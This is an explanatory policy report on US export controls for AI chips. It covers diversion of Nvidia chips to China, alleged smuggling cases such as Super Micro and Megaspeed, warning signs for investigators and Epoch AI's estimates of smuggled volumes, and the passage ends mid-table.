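# Leakage and Reverse Engineering of US AI Chips by Foreign Militaries: Risks and Evidence

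## What counts as a leak, and what counts as proof

US export controls require a government licence before anyone ships the most capable AI chips to China, Russia, Iran and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, introduced the controls in October 2022 and has revised them many times since. Their stated purpose is military, and BIS has described it as keeping China from buying advanced computing chips and from making chips "critical for military advantage".

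US AI chips still reach China, some under licence and some through smugglers, and news reports regularly link them to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Reports of leaks describe events as different as a university with defence ties ordering two processors, a civilian internet company appearing on a Pentagon list, and investigators finding an American component in the wreck of a Russian missile. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what the chips are, what US law forbids, and how much each kind of evidence proves.

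### The chips and the firms that make them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The Californian company Nvidia dominates the market. Its A100 came out in 2020, and the H100 and H200 of its "Hopper" generation followed in 2022 and 2024. The B200 belongs to the later Blackwell generation. An AI server is a single computer that typically holds eight of these chips, and a cluster is many servers joined by fast links so that they can work on one task. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, counted 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer chips in the Colossus cluster of the AI company xAI.

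Because chips work in clusters, a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, gives this as one reason Washington long withheld older chips as well as new ones. For the same reason, possession of two or eight chips is weak evidence that a military can train a large model, though that many may be plenty for a smaller job.

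No company makes an AI chip alone. Nvidia designs the logic die, the silicon that does the calculating. TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures most of Nvidia's dies. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells them. Companies such as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die and feed it data. TSMC or specialist contractors then do the packaging, which joins the die and memory into one working unit.

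The H100 and the H200 contain the same logic die, as the Institute for Progress explains, but the H100 has five memory stacks and the H200 has six of a more advanced type. Calculating speed usually limits training, while memory speed usually limits inference (running a finished model), so the H200's memory makes it better for inference.

### Three routes to a military user

The most familiar route is diversion, in which someone moves a finished chip to a buyer or country for which no export licence exists, for instance through a shell company in a third country. Another is copying, in which the military, or a firm that supplies it, obtains the technology rather than the product. It may do so by reverse engineering, which means working out from a finished chip how its maker designed or built it, or by stealing design files and factory know-how. The last route is through the civilian economy.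 An army institute can use chips that a civilian firm imported lawfully, pay for computing time on someone else's server, or download an AI model that a company trained on American chips.

"Leakage" in the broad sense covers all of these, but their legal status differs. Diversion breaks US export rules by definition. Taking apart a purchased chip is usually not an offence in itself, but stealing trade secrets is. A military researcher who downloads a freely available model may benefit from American hardware even though no chip changes hands and no one breaks a rule.

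Evidence of a breach is not by itself evidence of a military user, because US controls on the most capable chips apply to China as a whole. A smuggler violates them by supplying a video-game studio in Shenzhen as much as by supplying a missile laboratory.

### The performance threshold

The controls of October 2022 tested a chip in two ways, by its calculating power and by the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower links, which it could sell to China freely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test and relying on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

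TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels out the speed advantage. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is just over 15,800 either way. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence.

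| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Multiple of 4,800 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 1.04 | 0.32 |
| H100, H200 | about 989 | about 15,824 | 3.3 | 1 |
| B200 | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The line therefore falls just below the A100. The last column gives each chip's computing speed as a number of H100s, which makes mixed shipments comparable but ignores the H200's better memory.

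Published multiples of "the threshold" may not all use the same limit. The Institute for Progress puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the limit, compared with 3.3 times in the table. It is probably using the 2023 rule's second, lower limit of 1,600, which applies to chips that pack a lot of processing power into a small area of silicon. The chips' score of 15,824 is 9.9 times that limit.

US law reaches these chips even though a Taiwanese factory makes them. The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories produce with American technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also moved its controls up the supply chain, adding high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. A month later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set new checks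 for foundries and packaging firms. They must now presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise.

### Rules about the buyer

Some export rules depend on who receives a product rather than on its performance. The Entity List names organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually refuses. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but it suspended the change within weeks. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, the restrictions do not apply to a subsidiary merely because its parent is listed.

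BIS keeps a Military End-User List under the military end-use rule, but the rule also restricts exports to unlisted buyers when the seller knows that the goods will go to a foreign military or will help to develop, produce, operate or maintain military equipment. A "military end user" can be an army, an intelligence service or a company whose work supports military uses. The rule's weak point is that its reach over unlisted buyers depends on what the seller knows. A seller three transactions away from the final customer may not know where the goods will end up, or may deliberately avoid finding out.

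### The H200 opening of January 2026

Until the end of 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to ship chips of the H200's class to China under a presumption of denial. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 per cent share for the US government. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, but the B200 exceeds both limits.

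The conditions require the exporter to certify that, for each product, the computing power it sends to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. Military end users and organisations on the Entity List may not take part in the transaction or get remote access to the chips. If the buyer rents out computing time, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote customers in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

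Much of this depends on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter. BIS may check the certificates by any method it chooses, but the rule does not provide for inspections at the Chinese data centre. The rule also covers only exports from the United States, which is why chips from Taiwan first travel to America, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff. BIS still presumes denial for shipments to China from third countries and for sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies.

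Before the rule, an H200 in a Chinese server room had almost certainly been diverted, because Nvidia released the chip after the controls began. Now it may be a lawful import, and an investigator needs the serial number, the licence or the chain of sale to tell the difference.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Renting was for years the largest gap in the system, because the controls dealt with the movement of chips and a customer in Beijing could use a data centre in Malaysia without moving any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that the exporter knows will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. (The text speaks of "super intelligence" semiconductors,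 since an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use.)

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), "significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, or about 758 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users. It also adds a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion likely. Finally, it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced.

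The threshold makes sense if the worry is the training of large models, and BIS justifies the rule by citing the weapons design and cyber-espionage that such models could support. A limit of 758 does not stop a PLA institute that wants eight or twenty-four chips for a simulation, although the Entity List and the military end-use rule may still apply to the transaction.

### Who counts as military in China

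PLA units and the PLA's own academies clearly count as military. State arms makers, such as the aircraft group AVIC and the land-weapons group Norinco, are the next clearest case, though they also sell civilian goods. Universities are harder to classify. The Seven Sons of National Defence have long-standing ties to military research, but they also teach business and medicine and publish a great deal of ordinary science. The widest group is civilian firms that supply the military with anything from cloud services to batteries.

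BIS has licensed chip sales to firms that the Pentagon lists as alleged Chinese military companies. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and does not by itself block exports. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported on BIS licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published on 19 November 2026. The records show approvals of 150,000 chips for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for its rival Alibaba. Both are on the Pentagon's 2026 list, as are two other approved buyers, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD, though some recipients joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. A report that "a Chinese military company" has obtained Nvidia chips may therefore refer to a licensed sale to an internet company such as Tencent. It is better to name the organisation and the department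 within it, and to treat a place on the Pentagon's list as an allegation about the firm as a whole.

### A ladder of proof

Claims about military use become easier to compare when one asks how far up a ladder of five steps the evidence goes.

| Step | Typical evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A military buyer sought the chip | A tender that names the model | Whether any supplier could provide it |
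| A supplier won the contract | An award notice or signed contract | Whether the goods arrived, and whether they were genuine |
| The buyer received the chip | Serial numbers, an acceptance report, photographs | Who uses it, and for what |
| The buyer used it for military work | A technical paper or a recovered weapon that ties the chip to a military task | Whether another chip would have done as well |
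| It changed a military capability | Test or combat results that depend on the chip | How large and how lasting the change is |

Even in open and legal trade, licence approvals can greatly overstate the number of chips in use. Companies asked permission to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, then restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and has since stopped shipping them.

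Military use is harder to prove than a purchase, as a case at Northwestern Polytechnical University shows. The university, one of the Seven Sons, works on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) describes a procurement record, found by Reuters, in which the university bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan in October 2026. The record is good evidence of a contract and of a gap in the export controls, but poor evidence of military use, because the buyer was the university's management school.

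Evidence for the steps need not come in order. A chip in a drone's wreckage establishes both delivery and use, even if nobody finds the invoice. For rented computing, "received" means that the customer got access to the server, and for copying, it means that a factory produced working chips.

There is little public evidence for the upper steps of the ladder. Procurement rules require buyers to publish tenders, but no army publishes what a particular processor did for its missiles. We would therefore expect this lack of proof whether the chips matter a great deal to the PLA or hardly at all.

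## Tracing how chips are diverted

Smugglers often move AI chips inside complete servers and through a country where their sale is legal. Sending goods through an intermediate country is called transshipment. It has many ordinary uses, but it can also hide a server's destination if the smugglers use a shell buyer, a company that orders goods in its own name for a customer it does not disclose.

One of the most detailed public accounts of such a scheme comes from the prosecution of people connected to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. One defendant has pleaded guilty and another denies the charges. Much of the account comes from prosecutors, and no jury has yet ruled on it.

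### From the order to the unmarked box

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, sets out the alleged route:

1. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call only "Company-1", what to order.
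2. Company-1 placed the orders as if for itself. Its executives and the defendants prepared false papers that named it as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the sales.
3. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan.
4. From Taiwan the servers went to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
5. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

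Nobody held a licence for the last leg of the shipment, to China, although the servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips, which all required one at the time.

The earlier legs would have looked normal to an outsider. Until the rule of November 2026, an exporter generally needed no licence to sell such servers to an ordinary customer in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. A customs officer in Taiwan would have seen a server maker shipping to its own branch, and one in Southeast Asia would have seen a delivery to the buyer on the invoice. An outsider could have noticed a problem only by asking whether Company-1 could really use what it bought, or by watching its warehouse after delivery.

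In the March announcement, prosecutors put the value of everything Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025 at about $2.5 billion. This total is often misreported in the news as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors also allege that at least $510 million worth of servers assembled in the United States went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That figure covers only those few weeks and only US-assembled machines, so if the prosecutors are right, the amount that reached China through Company-1 lies somewhere between the two.

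A dollar figure gives only a rough idea of the number of chips. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a separate case in which would-be smugglers ordered 750 servers for $170 million, or about $227,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy 2,250 servers, which would hold 18,000 chips at eight per server. Servers with B200s cost more, so the true number may be much lower. An FBI official quoted in the March announcement spoke of "hundreds of servers", which would put the price of those in the spring shipments at more than half a million dollars each. A count of serial numbers would establish the actual number.

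### False papers and dummy servers

Super Micro's own export compliance staff became suspicious and, as Company-1's purchases grew, put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close summary of the indictment, describes how the defendants allegedly evaded these checks. Liaw and Chang worked to have the holds lifted. Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and agreed with Company-1's executives how to manage the auditors' access. He also helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its servers.

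The leases mattered because AI servers are hard to run discreetly. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 2,250 of them would need over 20 megawatts, not counting cooling. A company that has bought that many should have a building, a large electricity contract and engineers. Company-1 had to explain where its servers were because, according to prosecutors, they were already in China.

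For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with dummy servers, non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines. The Department of Justice says the scheme involved "thousands" of them. Some of the same dummies were used again in December 2025, when the US Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are still with the declared buyer. Before the inspectors came, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker and Super Micro contractor, unpacked the replicas with another broker. They used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them, then repacked the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

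An inspector who counts boxes and reads stickers can miss this kind of fraud, because a genuine sticker can be attached to a fake machine. It is safer to choose servers at random, switch them on, which exposes replicas immediately, and compare the serial numbers stored in the chips with the manufacturer's records.

Even if the boxed servers had been genuine, there would have been reason to ask why they were not in use. A buyer who has paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for a server loses money every month it sits in storage, because it earns nothing and loses value as newer chips come out. Short delays are common when a data centre is waiting for power, but a warehouse still full of boxed servers many months later is much harder to explain.

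### Where the case stands

The court unsealed the first indictment on 19 March 2026. Prosecutors charged Liaw, Chang and Sun with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States. The first charge carries up to 20 years in prison, and the other two carry up to five years each.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, lists four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that his sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial, and Chang has never appeared in court.

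Supermicro is not a defendant. It said in March that the alleged conduct broke its policies, and it suspended the two employees and dropped Sun as a contractor. The company has since blamed "three rogue individuals" and said that its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

Sun's plea is much stronger evidence of a smuggling conspiracy than an indictment alone would be. It does not establish what Liaw knew, and it provides no evidence about who used the servers in China.

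On 8 December prosecutors replaced the March charges with a superseding indictment. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese businessman, as a third defendant alongside Liaw and Chang. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed purchases of Nvidia servers, coordinated their shipment to China and used his companies to hide the real customers, including Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore. Shao and Chang are fugitives.

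The new charges also show that blocking a buyer by name may do little. Super Micro's compliance staff stopped sales to Megaspeed in late February 2025. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which draws on Associated Press reporting, gives the prosecutors' account of what followed. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the compliance checks. Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In July, a month after Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed, Liaw allegedly urged Shao to "quickly order 256 servers".

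Company-1 and Megaspeed are probably different companies. Company-1 openly received Super Micro servers in April and May 2025, and Super Micro was still auditing it in August, by which time Megaspeed had been off limits for months. The $2.5 billion and $510 million in the March announcement therefore probably do not measure Megaspeed's purchases.

### Did the servers reach the Chinese military?

The December charges link both the supplier's side and some customers to the Chinese military. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to the Justice Department, one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. The indictment alleges that he owns and runs an electronics company affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based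 Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Jamie McDonald, the US Attorney in Manhattan, said that the defendants diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, "including those with ties to the Chinese military". Inquisitr describes one customer as a conglomerate with such ties.

If prosecutors prove all of this, they will have shown that an organisation with military ties obtained US AI chips. That meets the "received" step on the ladder of proof, but for a company rather than the PLA. A conglomerate with military ties may also run a bank or a cloud service, so to show military use an investigator would still need the subsidiary's name, the building's address and some record of the work done there.

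News reports can also state the claim more strongly than their sources do. An AFP story in The Korea Times opens by describing chips allegedly directed to China, "including to the Chinese military", but the prosecutor it quotes later spoke only of customers with ties to the military.

Shao's own business calls for similar care. Prosecutors describe his companies as a front for other people's orders. He also supplies parts for missiles, so he could easily pass some of the AI servers he imports to his own engineers, and radar design is a plausible use for them. But a front company's name on a purchase order doesn't show that it kept the goods. Showing that would take a delivery address, an inventory or a witness.

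Sun's guilty plea does not confirm the military allegations, because he entered it two months before prosecutors published them. A trial may not settle them either, since a jury could convict every defendant of supplying China without deciding who the final customers were.

The most promising evidence may be the encrypted messages in which, according to the Department of Justice, the defendants and the brokers discussed where in China to send the servers. If those addresses come out at trial, investigators can compare them with the known sites of military institutes and arms makers.

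### Megaspeed

A cloud company is harder to judge than a shell company because it has a good reason to buy AI servers in bulk. Before November 2026, it could also rent them to many Chinese companies without breaking US rules. Large orders and Chinese customers therefore don't prove that Megaspeed smuggled servers. The question is whether the servers stayed where Megaspeed said they were.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), an AFP report on a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, describes what followed. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list, and US agents inspected its premises in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, the executive who led it at the time. The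 Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

Super Micro's staff blocked Megaspeed about four months before Nvidia did. The government had been investigating for at least four months before it asked Nvidia for records. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China.

Much of the public suspicion comes from a gap between the chips that Megaspeed imported and the chips that anyone could find at its sites. In principle the test is simple arithmetic:

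unexplained chips = chips imported − chips verified on site − chips lawfully resold or returned − chips in transit or storage

A large remainder is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many chips were smuggled. Import records may give dollar values rather than quantities. A cloud company may spread its servers over several countries, and some may belong to a customer or a leasing firm. The estimate also depends on the verified count, which can be too high if it includes dummy servers or too low if it misses a data centre. Fortune reported on 3 December 2026 that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said Nvidia stopped the sales because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. If so, the dispute was about whether the chips were in storage.

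Huang also told Congress that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. He testified that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably involved the "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, who sell to cloud companies and resellers, so its sales records may end well before the chips cross the border. The lack of evidence in Nvidia's files is therefore weak evidence that no diversion occurred. Nvidia has since delayed a quarterly report while it examines possible export violations.

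Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, which says it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry. But the December indictment appears to be the first time US law enforcement has formally linked the company to smuggling, according to Oreskovic.

US officials also suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence and of taking part in an operation around Jensen Huang, to whom she is not related. China denies the allegation. On 8 December the New York Times, citing US intelligence sources, reported that several Megaspeed executives had been in direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. The indictment does not name Alice Huang or accuse her of a crime, although a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that she is the "Owner-1" it mentions. Prosecutors have not accused Jensen Huang or Nvidia of taking part in the scheme. Singapore has said that its own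 inquiry is not about espionage.

Espionage and smuggling have to be proved separately. If a spy agency directed Megaspeed's executives, it would be more likely that the Chinese state wanted the servers for itself. But contact with an agency does not show that the agency received any servers, and an executive can have intelligence links while her company sells to the highest bidder.

### Other smugglers, other methods

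The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and concealed who would receive them. They did not use a supposed foreign data centre as cover. Investigators traced more than $50 million of the money behind the scheme to China. In a case like this, customs declarations and bank transfers are better evidence than a warehouse visit, because the false statements are about what is being shipped and who has paid for it.

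Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly tried something close to the Super Micro route but failed. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* accuses them of trying to buy chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. According to Gerut, they set up a group chat called "GPU Partnership" in May 2023 and prepared false certificates for Thai buyers. That October they ordered 750 servers, 600 of which needed a licence for export to China. A company's compliance controls stopped the order, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. When Kelly drafted a sales pitch that mentioned Chinese buyers, Zheng told him to delete every reference to China.

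A seller's checks are weaker when the people who make them are less independent. Compliance staff raised the alarm at Super Micro too. The main difference is that the scheme there allegedly involved a co-founder who could get a hold lifted.

In a smaller case in Florida, prosecutors allege that Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li used a fake property company in Tampa as a front to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. About 400 A100s got through between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s.

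### Warning signs

Several features recur in these cases. Investigators can check most of them without secret intelligence, but all of them can have innocent causes.

| Warning sign | How to check it | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer has no obvious use for AI servers | Company register, accounts, staff, earlier business | A new firm is entering the cloud market |
| Its data centres are too small for its orders | Confirm leases with the landlord and power supply with the utility | A new site is under construction |
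| Servers stay in boxes for months | Open a random sample, switch it on and read the chips' serial numbers | Power or cooling is late |
| A forwarder moves servers into unmarked boxes | Warehouse invoices, camera footage, weights on shipping papers | Protection against theft |
| A new buyer appears soon after the seller blocks another | Compare owners, addresses, phone numbers and payers | Coincidence in a fast-growing market |
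| Someone other than the buyer pays | Bank records and loan agreements | A parent company or lender is funding the purchase |
| Sales staff press for the release of a hold or choose the auditor | Internal messages and the auditor's contract | Impatience over a large commission |

Checks against outside records are much harder to defeat than checks of what the buyer provides. A buyer can forge its own lease, website and end-user certificate, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly forged even the servers. But the landlord, the electricity company and the bank each keep records for their own reasons, and the buyer would have to corrupt them as well. An investigator with limited time should start with those records and compare the power the buyer has contracted for with the number of servers it says it is running.

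The sequence of events can be as revealing as any single document. A Japanese company's request for 1,000 servers looks more suspicious if it comes a few weeks after the seller turned away a Singapore firm, especially if the same Chinese businessman is paying. Sellers who screen each order separately will miss this, because the request might look ordinary by itself. An investigator should therefore compare all customers' orders, including those the seller refused.

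An investigator can also start with a server found in China and work backwards. The chip's serial number should lead from Nvidia to the server maker and then to the first buyer. That buyer's invoices, shipping papers and bank records may then show where the server went next. Investigators often lose the trail at the repacking warehouse, where the branded box and its label are removed, but the serial number inside the machine still identifies the last company that claimed to own it.

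## Estimating how many chips have been diverted

Court cases cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed. To estimate the rest, researchers measure the flow of smuggled chips at two points. They use indictments and company audits to roughly estimate how many chips leave legal supply chains. They also estimate how many are sold in China, using reporters' counts of sellers and what those sellers say about their sales. Almost every smuggled chip passes both points, so the two estimates should be roughly equal.

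The most detailed public estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI computing. Its median estimate is that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure excludes foreign servers that Chinese customers rent.

### The named allegations

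Epoch began by listing the diversions that prosecutors or journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The twelve entries add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

Two entries make up nearly nine-tenths of that total. Epoch counts 141,000 H100-equivalents for the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers that Company-1 bought. Prosecutors gave a value in dollars, so this number depends on Epoch's assumption that about half the chips were B200s. The other entry is Megaspeed, with 111,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch's entry covers the missing 50,000 chips. The remaining ten entries range from 10,000 H100s linked to the Singapore firm Aperia down to six A100s that a student carried.

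### From allegations to a total

Epoch adjusts the list for false or exaggerated allegations and for smuggling that never comes to light. It assumes that the reports are 80 per cent accurate, with a range of 61 to 94 per cent. Its median assumption is that the public cases cover about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent (a note to the study gives 10 to 60).

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch drew on the rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can go back through the records and find earlier shipments. The comparison is loose because the estimate depends on the share of chips detected, not the share of schemes. Schemes that move thousands of servers leave more traces than small ones, which would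 make 25 per cent too low. But cases also take a long time to surface, so some large schemes from 2025 may still be secret. Epoch points to the long gap between the Bureau of Industry and Security's hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 and the first indictment.

A simplified version of the calculation is:

total smuggled = alleged chips × share of allegations that are true ÷ share of smuggling detected

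Multiplying 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents by an accuracy of 80 per cent gives 225,600. The table divides that figure by each of three detection rates, then repeats the calculation with a shorter list.

| Share detected | Starting from 282,000 | Starting from 191,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.26 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 902,000 | 612,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |

The results in the middle column are well above Epoch's figures for this end of the flow (a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million). Most of the difference comes from the two largest cases, which Epoch discounts separately. It assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers went to China, and that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips did. Using the midpoint of each range reduces the list's total to about 191,000 chips, which brings the results in the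 last column close to Epoch's published range.

The remaining gap at the median probably comes from uncertainty about the smaller cases and from how Epoch combined its assumptions. Epoch used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the range for each assumption.

Epoch calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. That confidence depends on unreported smuggling, because the reported cases would total only about 100,000 if Megaspeed diverted nothing and only half of Company-1's servers reached China.

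### Counting from the Chinese end

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. Selling these chips is not illegal in China, so vendors can advertise openly. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

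Epoch assumes there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It generally assumes that each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, but raises the upper limit to a yearly rate of 40,000 for April to July 2025. The US government was then blocking sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and a single seller called Gate of the Era reportedly sold almost $400 million of smuggled chips. Some buyers also arrange their own imports without a vendor. Epoch assumes, as a median, that vendors handle 82 per cent of diverted chips, and scales up its estimate to include the rest.

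For 2024, the geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor. Multiplying them gives 117,000 chips, or 143,000 after allowing for buyers who bypass the vendors. This estimate is uncertain mainly because the top of the range for chips per vendor is 59 times the bottom. Eight vendors selling 12,000 chips each would sell about as many as 60 typical vendors, so an investigator would learn more by finding the few largest sellers than by counting vendors.

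This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch then averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both estimates include a small chance of very high totals, which pull up the averages.

Averaging the two sides also narrows the range, because an extreme draw from one is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. This narrowing is justified only if the two sides' errors are unrelated, but the sides share some evidence. Five small cases appear on both lists, and the Financial Times's report of $1 billion in sales during the H20 ban may include servers from the Super Micro scheme. This overlap makes the range too narrow, but it does not inflate the total, because Epoch averages the two sides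 rather than adding them.

### Why the earlier estimates are not independent

Two earlier estimates are lower than Epoch's but well within its range. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the first for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were diverted in 2024, according to CNAS's announcement of their paper (2025). Aqib Zakaria made the second for ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, by extending the first through 2025.

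| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% range for both years | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

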